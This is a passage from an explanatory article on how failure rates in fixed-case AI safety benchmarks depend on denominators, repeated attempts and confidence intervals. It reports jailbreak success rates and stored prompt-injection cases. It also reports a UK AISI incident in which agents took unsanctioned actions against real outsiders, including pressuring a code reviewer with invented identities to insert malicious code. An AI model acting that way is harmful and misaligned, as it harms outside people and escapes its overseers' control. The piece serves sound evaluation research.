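# Denominators and uncertainty in the failure rates of fixed-case safety benchmarks

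## Cases, outcomes and rates

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system does something harmful, such as writing instructions for a weapon or sending a customer's records to a stranger. In a fixed-case benchmark, the designers write the test items in advance and leave them unchanged, so every system gets the same items. Testers run a system on each item, decide which responses were unsafe, and publish the percentage that were unsafe (or safe).

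Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes. A list of 400 items may well produce fewer than 400 clear verdicts, and the tester then has to decide which number to divide by, so two testers with the same logs can report different percentages without either making a mistake.

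### From prompt to verdict

A *case* is one fixed prompt, scenario or task in a benchmark. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) has 375 cases built around office work that a company hands to an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act. In one case, a supervisor in accounts payable asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's files has lowered it to 50,000. The agent ought to find the notice and hold the payment. 187 cases contain a trap of this sort, and the other 188 are legitimate twins. In the twin of the payment case, the notice takes effect only later, so the agent should approve the payment.

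A *run* is one execution of the tested system on one case. The system includes the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings and, for an agent, the harness, which is the software that stores the agent's state, loads its tools and drives the model from step to step. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 328 cases in which an attacker's text sits in an agent's memory, skill files or other stored material until a later, harmless request triggers it. The model GPT-5.6-Sol failed in 16.93% of scored runs inside one harness, Claude Code, and in 3.96% inside another, Codex CLI, so each figure is a failure rate for the whole system rather than for the model alone.

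The run produces a response, which is either text or a record of what the agent did. A *judge*, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the response is a *failure*, meaning that the benchmark's rules count it as unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the response as R = L(P), where L is the system and P is the prompt. The judge J gives R the value 1 if it meets the criteria for unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. A failure rate is the average of these values. In the payment case, the judge is a program that checks the agent's actions against the policy in force. Other benchmarks ask a second language model to read the response, and either kind of judge can be wrong.

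A run that ends with no usable verdict is a *null result*. This can occur when the run times out, the provider's filter blocks the request, the model returns an empty output, or the judge gives an unreadable reply or refuses to score the answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports that Claude, serving as judge, declined to score two of the six prompts in the safety category, whatever the tested model had answered. The original report did not mention that the category average was based on only four prompts.

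### The table of counts

Two invented models, A and B, are tested on the same 400 cases, with one run per case. A's runs yield 370 verdicts, 37 of them failures, and 30 null results. B's runs yield 320 verdicts, 28 of them failures, and 80 null results. Nobody has yet checked the judge's work on either model.

| Row | What it counts | Model A | Model B | Failures divided by this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
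| Listed | Cases on the benchmark's list | 400 | 400 | A 9.25%, B 7.0% |
| Run | Executions that the tester started | 400 | 400 | A 9.25%, B 7.0% |
| Completed | Runs that ended without a technical error | 370 to 400 | 320 to 400 | A 9.25% to 10.0%, B 7.0% to 8.75% |
| Given a verdict | Runs that the judge marked pass or failure | 370 | 320 | A 10.0%, B 8.75% |
| Audited | Verdicts that an independent checker examined | 0 | 0 | No rate yet |
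| Failed | Verdicts of failure | 37 | 28 | (the numerator) |

The *full-set rate* is failures divided by all cases on the benchmark's list, which gives 37/400 = 9.25% for A and 28/400 = 7.0% for B. The *scored-only rate* is failures divided by the cases that received a verdict, which gives 37/370 = 10.0% for A and 28/320 = 8.75% for B. Since the numerator is the same, the full-set rate is never higher than the scored-only rate, and the two are equal when there are no null results or no failures. The "completed" row holds a range because it depends on where the null results arose. A timeout is an incomplete run, while an unreadable reply from the judge follows a completed one.

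In real benchmarks the first two rows often differ. A system may be unable to attempt some of the cases. Zhang and colleagues tested seven harnesses, and one of them, OpenCode, lacked the mechanisms that 70 of the 328 cases require, so they left those cases out of its score. They also define coverage, the share of the full list that was scored, to accompany each score. Repeating cases raises the count instead. Zhao and Lin ran 375 cases three times on each of 12 models, for a total of 13,500 runs. The rate per run need not equal the rate per case.

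Zhao and Lin's results include only 13,326 of those 13,500 runs. In the other 174, the agent asked someone for verification and the benchmark had no scripted answer. An *excluded case* is one that testers remove from the denominator, either because it gave a null result or because they think the case itself is defective. All 174 exclusions were runs of legitimate twins, so they did not change the rate of prohibited actions. They did change the share of matched pairs in which the agent both avoids the trap and completes the legitimate job. Counting the 174 as failed pairs would lower that share by as much as 7.7 percentage points for one model.

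A benchmark also needs a rule for which runs count as "completed". *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) re-examined the files of a medical accuracy test, not a safety test. The plan called for 300 reports, but one file was absent and two were empty, which left 297 usable reports. The two empty files were logged as "ok", so a count based on the logs would have been 299.

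Software defaults matter most in the verdict row. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate log fields for the size of the dataset, the planned runs, the runs completed without error, and the samples that a scorer did and did not score, as listed in its reference page *inspect_ai.log*. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through an accuracy calculation for four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring, and one reply from the grading model that the software cannot parse. Inspect divides by the two samples that have a verdict and reports 1/2. If the third sample had instead failed while the model was still working, and the tester had chosen to score partial work, it could have counted as wrong, making the accuracy 1/3. Dividing by all four samples gives 1/4.

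The audited row covers what was examined in an *audit*, an independent check, usually by people, of the verdicts or of the cases themselves. *Audit coverage* is the share examined. In *EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read images, two annotators labelled 200 records without seeing the judge's output, and the judge matched their settled answer on the main decision in 92.5% of them. Those 200 records are the denominator for the judge's agreement with people, but they do not by themselves give a failure rate for any tested model. The failed row can also be a denominator, in statements that begin "among failures". Such a figure is a *conditional rate*, meaning that its denominator is a subset defined by an earlier outcome.

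Changing the denominator can reorder a ranking. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a capability benchmark, Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the 100 public tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 69%, because the tasks triggered the provider's biological-risk classifier. One scoring rule gives a score of −1 to every run without a valid file. The two models rise to the top of thirteen configurations under another rule, which excludes refusals and other missing submissions.

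### Rare failures and missing answers

Accuracy tests conventionally score a missing answer as zero, since a model that did not answer did not answer correctly. Inspect does this by default when a model returns nothing or the scorer detects a refusal, and *StructureClaw* (2026), a capability benchmark for structural engineering, keeps unavailable evaluations in a fixed denominator as zeros. In a safety test, a missing answer has no obvious value. An empty reply to a request for weapon instructions harms nobody, but it does not show that the model would have refused if the connection had held. Zhao and Lin count a provider's block as a safe stop in a trap case, unless the harm had already happened, and as an unfinished job in a legitimate twin. Zhang and colleagues never count an unfinished run as safe. Both rules are defensible, but they would give different rates on the same logs.

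Failures are also often rare. On Zhao and Lin's trap cases, the two safest models, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol, each avoided the prohibited action in 99.1% of runs, which works out to five harmful runs in 561. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with some of the evidence missing, reports baseline rates of unsafe action of 3.0% for GPT-6-Luna and 4.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash before any evidence is removed. A sixth harmful run would raise a count of five by 20%, while one more right answer would raise a count of 300 by only about 0.3%. Null results can easily outnumber failures, as in B, which has 80 null results and 28 failures. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M2.5 running inside Claude Code failed in 54.26% of scored runs.

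### The number calculated and the quantity wanted

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain what such percentages mean. Suppose that 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, against 65% of those on a new one. These figures are beyond dispute for the people in the trial, but doctors want to know how patients in general would fare under each treatment, including the many who were not in the trial. Statisticians call the trial figure an *estimate* and the quantity it is meant to approximate the *estimand*. The claim that the new treatment is better is about estimands. It also relies on a judgement that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, when side effects or cost might matter too.

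A comparison between two estimates is invalid at any sample size if their estimands differ, as when researchers compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this happens regularly with the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts or cases in which the judge finds the unwanted behaviour. They add that the judge is only a proxy for the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the provider's policy.

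Model A's 10.0% is an exact description of the results, since 37 of 370 verdicts were failures, but it could also estimate several things. One is A's *benchmark rate*, its expected failure rate on these 400 cases. Language models usually sample their output, so a second pass might produce 33 failures or 41. Another is the *population rate*, the expected failure rate over the wider class of cases from which these 400 are assumed to come. The denominator also affects what is estimated. The full-set rate estimates how often a listed case ends in a recorded failure, and the scored-only rate estimates how often a run that reaches a verdict ends in one. Both can differ from the rate A would have shown if all 400 runs had produced a verdict.

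*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the same point about agent leaderboards in general. The same set of runs can support a score for the tasks as tested or a score reweighted to match a stated mix of tasks, and the two scores can rank the systems differently. Reweighting requires a stated mix, which safety benchmarks often lack. Zhang and colleagues expanded 79 hand-made designs into their 328 cases by rules fixed beforehand, and they say that the scores describe performance on that final set, not how common such attacks are in the world. Zhao and Lin likewise decline to treat their rates as estimates of risk in production. Yu and colleagues recommend "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" where benchmark papers now write "probability". Model A would then have an observed frequency of 37 failures in 370 verdicts, from a list of 400 cases.

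## Counting by case, by attempt or by action

Model A ran once on each case, so it had as many failed runs as failed cases. The two counts can differ when testers run a case more than once. Zhao and Lin ran each of their 187 trap cases three times. Their two safest models each had five harmful runs, which could have come from as few as two cases or as many as five. Each model's failure rate was therefore 0.9% per run, but between 1.1% and 2.7% of the cases failed at least once, and at most one case (0.5%) failed all three times.

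### Three rates for repeated attempts

An *attempt* is one run of a case. Suppose each attempt at a case fails with a fixed probability p, which can differ between cases, and that attempts are independent. Testers can calculate three different rates from K attempts per case.

| Rate | Share that it gives | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| One-attempt rate | Attempts that fail | Average of p over the cases |
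| Any-of-K rate | Cases that fail at least once in K attempts | Average of 1 − (1 − p)^K |
| All-of-K rate | Cases that fail in every one of K attempts | Average of p^K |

The second formula gives the probability that at least one of K attempts fails, by subtracting from 1 the probability that all K pass. Each attempt passes with probability 1 − p, so all K pass with probability (1 − p)^K. When K is 1, the three rates are equal. For larger K, the any-of-K rate is never below the one-attempt rate, and the all-of-K rate is never above it.

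The gap between the per-case and per-attempt failure rates depends on how the failures are spread over the cases. Suppose two more invented models, C and D, are run on the same list of 400 cases. Model C has a 1% chance of failing each case on any attempt. Model D always fails four of the cases and never fails the other 396.

| Rate | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 1% |
| Any of 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
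| Any of 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| All of 2 | 0.01% | 1% |

After 100 attempts per case, C has failed at least once on about 254 cases (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634), while D has failed on the same four as before.

C and D are the two extremes for a given one-attempt rate. The any-of-K rate is highest when all cases have the same p and lowest when every case either always fails or never does. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises, so moving some failure probability from a case that seldom fails to one that often fails lowers the first case's any-of-K rate by more than it raises the second's. If a benchmark reports a one-attempt rate of 1%, its any-of-100 rate could be anywhere from 1% to 63.4%. Putting the benchmark's average into the formula gives only the upper end of that range.

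A single pass over the cases cannot separate C from D, since both would show about four failures. A second pass can separate them, because D would fail the same four cases again, whereas the number of cases C failed both times would average only 0.04.

### One attempt and ordinary use

The one-attempt rate is the natural choice for a company that wants to know how many harmful responses its users will receive. If users send a million requests in the same mix as the test cases, C and D will each produce about 10,000 failures. D's failure rate depends much more on that mix. If D's four bad cases made up 5% of real requests instead of 1%, its failure rate in use would be 5%, while C's would still be 1%.

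Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for counting by attempt by analogy with reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component to find out how often it fails. Most safety benchmarks cover many kinds of prompt but run each prompt only one to three times. Broadwater runs the same prompts many times at several temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) and estimates the probability that one response fails. On a shared set of about 90 prompts, models that scored similarly when each prompt was run only a few times could have substantially different failure rates under repetition. Broadwater counts a response as a failure unless the judge labels it both safe and coherent, so the rates include gibberish as well as harmful output. The method also treats responses as independent, which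 Broadwater calls an approximation because conditions on the provider's servers could affect many responses at once and make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) also count by response in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which tests how well models withstand jailbreaks, or prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then transformed by each of 11 attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unchanged requests to 18.65% for the transformed ones.

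They call the share of unsafe responses under attack the attack success rate. Other researchers use the same name for the share of *requests* that draw an unsafe response at least once, and the two measures can differ widely. If every system received every request under all 11 attacks, a rate of 18.65% amounts to about two unsafe responses per request. That average could mean that 18.65% of the requests drew unsafe responses under every attack and the rest under none, or that every request drew one under at least one attack, in which case the second measure would be 100%.

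### Repeated attempts and a persistent adversary

An attacker can resend a refused request and may need only one useful answer, so the any-of-K rate fits this situation. Resending doesn't help against D, because four requests work on the first attempt and the other 396 never work. Against C, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each request gets an answer to most of them.

Comparing an any-of-K rate with a one-attempt rate can mislead because the two estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an established one, both against the model Llama 2 13B Chat.

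For the established attack, Huang and colleagues optimised each prompt over 500 steps and then generated a single response. For the new attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The 0.31 is therefore the success rate for a single attempt, while the 0.89 is close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the established attack would also get 392 attempts, one with each of 392 prompts from its 500 optimisation steps.

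They then ran an experiment to measure how much the extra attempts had contributed. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 in all but the highest-temperature settings, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random.

The probabilities for individual prompts explain the difference. At higher temperatures, many prompts worked less often, while others went from almost never working to working occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a prompt that goes from 0% to 2% gains a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. In the terms used above, a higher temperature made the models less like D and more like C. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable, but the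 new experiment mostly did not support this for single attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts but the unmodified prompts only one. With one attempt, the unmodified prompts had a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak had scored 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but repetition alone probably accounts for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success on this model. Readers can rarely make such corrections themselves, because many papers define the rate ambiguously and don't release the code that calculates it or a log of individual responses.

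Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also repeated unchanged requests. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of three automated judges. They then generated 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. The success rate was now 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a larger language model applying written criteria. One author's informal reading of the answers gave about 42%.

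The 100% means that, for each request, at least one of 100 answers contained no listed refusal phrase. Only 50 of the 5,000 answers, or 1%, would have been enough for that result. Some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Maple and colleagues give the same ambiguity as one reason they failed to reproduce some published success rates. They note that "success" can mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that it delivered what the harmful request asked for.

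Taking the worst of many responses also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as failures, independently each time, a model that never fails would appear to fail 63.4% of cases with 100 attempts per case, the same rate as model C. Testers who report an any-of-K rate therefore need a more accurate judge than testers who report a one-attempt rate, or enough human labels to correct for the judge's errors.

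The size of the effect is uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues used one small, old model, did not repeat the whole experiment, and had not validated the model judge. But 42% and 50% are both far above the 0% that single responses gave, and a tester who sees one refusal cannot conclude that the model would refuse 100 times.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against another model, Vicuna 7B, an attack that presents the request as fiction scored 32% with one response per request, and an attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewording attack scored 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

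Any choice of K is an assumption about the attacker. A hundred attempts may be realistic for someone running an open-weight model at home, but unrealistic where a provider closes accounts after a few harmful requests. Extra attempts also help an attacker less if they cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. D's curve would stay flat at 1%, while C's would start at 1% and rise towards 100%.

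### When every attempt has to fail

An all-of-K rate is useful for finding failures that happen reliably. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue in *The Great Pretender* that a jailbreak prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck, and that the usual success rate does not distinguish between them. They count a prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all K times. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models, using two versions of the Llama Guard judge.

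Going from one verdict to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge tested. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

This drop came entirely from the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it should always give the same verdict on the same response, the rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. In this experiment, the p in p^k is the probability that the judge calls a response harmful, so the lower rate is not evidence that the tested model behaved inconsistently.

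They illustrate the effect with ten responses. Seven are clearly harmful, and three are borderline, each with an even chance of being judged harmful. With one verdict per response, the rate can fall anywhere from 70% to 100% and averages 85%. If a response counts as harmful only when it is judged harmful ten times out of ten, the borderline ones almost never count, and the rate is almost always 70%. This 15-point drop is within the range they measured.

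A separate test also repeated the tested model's responses. In this test, the attack procedure accepted a prompt only if it produced a harmful response in all k tries. Raising k from one to ten increased the later ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points, because the stricter selection had already removed prompts that succeeded by chance. A larger k can therefore lower the success rate when it applies to scoring but raise it when it applies to prompt selection.

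The exact effect sizes call for caution because the results section mentions an evaluation set of 10 prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000. With 10 prompts, one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 percentage points. This discrepancy matters less for the finding about the judge's temperature, since the rates did not change at all when the judge's randomness was removed.

An all-of-K rate would be a very lenient headline figure for a safety benchmark. Model C gives a harmful response to one request in 100, but its all-of-2 rate is 0.01%, or one case in 10,000.

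### Runs and actions

A rate per run gives the same weight to a run with one harmful action as to a run with ten. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts both runs and actions, though for a capability evaluation rather than a safety benchmark. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and the providers' misuse filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations outside the exercise, and the investigators catalogued 19 such actions.

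Counted by run, the rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. Counted by action, it is 19/122, or 0.16 actions per run. The second figure is an average count, so it could exceed 1, and it does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong.

UK AISI also gives the number of runs for the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were in one run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5.

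| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

The overall 8.2% pools the runs of different models, so it depends on how many runs each model happened to get. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had held, about 26 would have included an unsanctioned action.

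Unlike a count of runs, a count of actions gives some idea of the extent of the harm. The most serious sequence in the report was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. In a count of runs, this is one failure, the same as a run with one minor breach. But to count actions, someone has to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and a plain total gives a trivial action the same weight as a grave one. The investigators therefore also assessed each event for its potential to cause harm. In October, UK AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project.

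Actions within a run are also seldom independent. UK AISI states that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. An error margin calculated as if the 19 actions, or even the 10 runs, were independent would be too narrow.

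The unit can also be the incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about two incidents per 100,000 runs. UK AISI's figure of 8.2% is nearly 4,000 times higher, but it counts runs rather than incidents. UK AISI treated all 19 actions as one incident, and one incident in 122 runs is 0.8%, about 400 times Anthropic's rate. The remaining gap doesn't measure relative safety, because Anthropic counted break-ins by models that should have had no internet access, while UK AISI counted any out-of-scope action against outsiders by agents that had been given it.

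## How precisely a fixed set of cases measures a failure rate

Model A's 37 failures in 370 verdicts can estimate either its benchmark rate or its population rate. Randomness in A's responses makes both estimates uncertain, but the choice of cases adds uncertainty only to the population estimate.

Two invented models, E and F, show how different the two uncertainties can be. Each fails 40 of 400 cases, or 10%, when testers run every case once. Model E fails the same 40 cases on every run and no others. Model F has a 10% chance of failing each case on each run.

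If testers rerun the same 400 cases, E fails the same 40, so a single pass gives its benchmark rate of 10% without error. Its population rate is still uncertain, because another 400 cases might include 33 that E fails, or 48. Suppose the cases are independent draws from a large class in which E fails one case in ten. Across many samples of 400, the number of failures then has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6 cases, or 1.5 percentage points. This standard deviation of the estimated rate is called its *standard error*. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the population rate in 95% of such samples. In large samples it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for E is 10% ± 2.9 points.

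For F, the same calculation describes repeated runs of the same cases. A second run would usually give between 28 and 52 failures, so F's benchmark rate is uncertain by 2.9 points after one run. Its population rate is uncertain by the same amount, since F would behave the same way on new cases.

### Variance within cases and between cases

Most systems fall somewhere between E and F. To see where, let p be the probability that the system fails a given case, and let μ be the average of p over the class of cases. One run on a randomly drawn case is a failure with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). This variance has two parts:

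- The within-case part, W, is the average of p(1 − p). This equals μ minus the average of p².
- The between-case part, B, is the variance of p. This equals the average of p² minus μ².

Adding B and W cancels the average of p² and leaves μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). With n cases and R runs per case, the measured failure rate has variance W/(nR) as an estimate of the benchmark rate, and B/n + W/(nR) as an estimate of the population rate. Extra runs per case therefore shrink only the W/(nR) term, while extra cases shrink both terms.

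A third invented model, G, fails each of 80 of the 400 cases half the time and never fails the other 320, so its average failure rate is also 10%. The table gives 95% margins in percentage points.

| Model | W | B | Benchmark rate, 1 run | Benchmark rate, 5 runs | Population rate, 1 run | Population rate, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | ±2.9 | ±2.9 |
| F | 0.09 | 0 | ±2.9 | ±1.3 | ±2.9 | ±1.3 |
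| G | 0.05 | 0.04 | ±2.2 | ±1.0 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 |

With one run per case, the population margin is 2.9 points for all three models because W and B always add up to 0.09, so a tester can calculate it without knowing the split between them. The benchmark margin depends on the split, and a single pass gives no information about the split. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with one run per task, any interval that is reliable for every possible fixed set must stay wide on some sets where the estimate is exactly right. Here, E's score has no error, but the tester cannot rule out that E behaves like F.

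Two runs per case are enough to estimate W as half the share of cases on which the two runs disagree. F's runs would disagree on about 18% of cases, giving an estimate of 0.09, G's on about 10%, giving 0.05, and E's on none, giving 0.

### Which of the two rates to estimate

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, argues for the population rate in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The score then measures an underlying skill, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. For pass-or-fail scores this is almost exactly √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the average score. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), gives the reason that the original conclusions should generally still hold if someone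 wrote a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves the choice open. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. If a pass counts as a correct answer, these are 100% minus the benchmark rate and 100% minus the population rate, respectively. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often want to make claims about generalized accuracy, but they should state which accuracy they mean and calculate its uncertainty accordingly.

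Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three capability benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared ordinary averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a type of regression that can handle right-or-wrong outcomes. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the tested model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analyst in this version assumes the difficulties follow a common distribution, such as a bell curve.

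On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation of the question results divided by √n, was much too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counted differences between questions as noise. It was valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed it, and the mixed model narrowed it further. But the mixed model needs more assumptions, and NIST claims the improvement only when that model is well specified. Some pairs of language models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

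The mixed model also estimates how the variance divides between W and B. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less when the models repeated a question and more from one question to another. This is consistent with the sum above, because two tasks with the same average have the same total to divide between W and B. The table task is closer to model E, and the logic task is closer to F.

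*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed models to two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, with a separate term for each prompt to account for repeated runs.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends targeting the fixed set when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when someone reports a score on a published list or compares two models on the same problems. Ye recommends the super-population when the problems stand in for a wider range of tasks. By this rule, a company checking whether an update broke anything on its own regression tests wants the benchmark rate, while a regulator asking how often a model would help with requests like those in the test wants the population rate.

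### How much repetition helps

Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the population estimate by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the model's temperature to make its answers repeatable does not solve this problem. In Miller's true-or-false example with the same even spread, a model at zero temperature always gives the answer to which it had assigned the higher probability. W falls to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single run before the change, but repetition can no longer reduce it. If the probabilities had been spread evenly from one third to 1 instead, the average score would also have risen from 67% to 75%, so the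 tester would be measuring a different system.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split on a capability benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompt templates. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so most models were closer to E than to F. Unlimited repetition would narrow the population interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model with the largest reduction.

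They also tested the common shortcut of treating one model's 495 runs (five on each of 99 problems) as independent results. The resulting interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

If each run costs the same and new cases are free, a tester who wants the population rate should run as many cases as the budget allows, once each. But good cases are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per case as √((W/B) × (cost of a case ÷ cost of a run)), where W is the variance between runs of the same case and B is the variance between cases. On their benchmark, running each case more than once becomes worthwhile when a new case costs more than about 3.5 runs. They still recommend two or three runs per case in a pilot, because W can't be estimated from one.

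These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature or more cases of moderate difficulty would probably increase W. The figures don't establish a comparable split for a safety benchmark, because a system could refuse a harmful request reliably or only most of the time.

### Cases that nobody drew at random

Treating the result as a population rate assumes that the cases are a random sample, but people usually write safety benchmark cases by hand, often to target weaknesses they already know about. There is no list of "all prompts similar to these" to sample from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own problems, which were the most recent public ones on a programming website. They call the set a census of one window of time and the population reading an idealisation.

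*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a methods paper about models that screen abstracts for literature reviews, takes the objection further. It argues that researchers who have a model's decision on every abstract in a review have the complete population, so sampling error is meaningless unless they specify a wider one. It accepts intervals when researchers test a random subset to learn about the rest. A safety tester is in the same position when running 400 cases drawn at random from a bank of 5,000, or when using software that generates cases at random by a stated procedure.

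For hand-written cases, a population interval can still indicate how much the rate might have changed if the same people had written another 400 cases by the same method. This is useful because few readers care only about the 400 prompts on the list. But the interval depends on treating the cases as independent draws. It may be too narrow if the designers wrote half their cases about one topic, and too wide if they deliberately spread the cases evenly over many topics. It also cannot correct for a difference between the test cases and real requests. If the designers kept only prompts that an earlier model had failed on, adding more prompts of that kind would give a more precise estimate of an unusually high rate.

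The objection therefore limits what a population interval means more than it rules out using one. It doesn't affect the benchmark rate, which needs no assumption about where the cases came from. A brief label can make clear which kind of uncertainty a paper reports. For example, *SIEVES* (2026), a capability paper on models that answer questions about images, describes its standard deviations across five runs as variability on the fixed benchmark, rather than uncertainty from sampling another test set.

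### Three intervals for a failure rate

Suppose now that each case has one run and that the cases are independent draws from a wider class. Let r be the observed failure rate and N the number of verdicts. The *normal interval* is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N).

For Model A's 37 failures in 370 verdicts, r is 0.1 and the standard error is √(0.09/370) = 0.0156, so the interval runs from 6.9% to 13.1%. This interval doesn't account for the 30 null results, which need separate treatment. For two failures in 50, r is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.0277, so the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is also too low.

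The formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so the normal interval can exclude true rates that are consistent with the data. For example, the interval excludes 12%, but if the true rate were 12%, the standard error would be 4.6 points rather than 2.8, and an observed rate of 4% would be within 1.96 standard errors of it.

The *Wilson interval* fixes this by testing each possible true rate t with the standard error that t itself implies. It keeps every t for which

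(r − t)² ≤ 1.96² × t(1 − t)/N.

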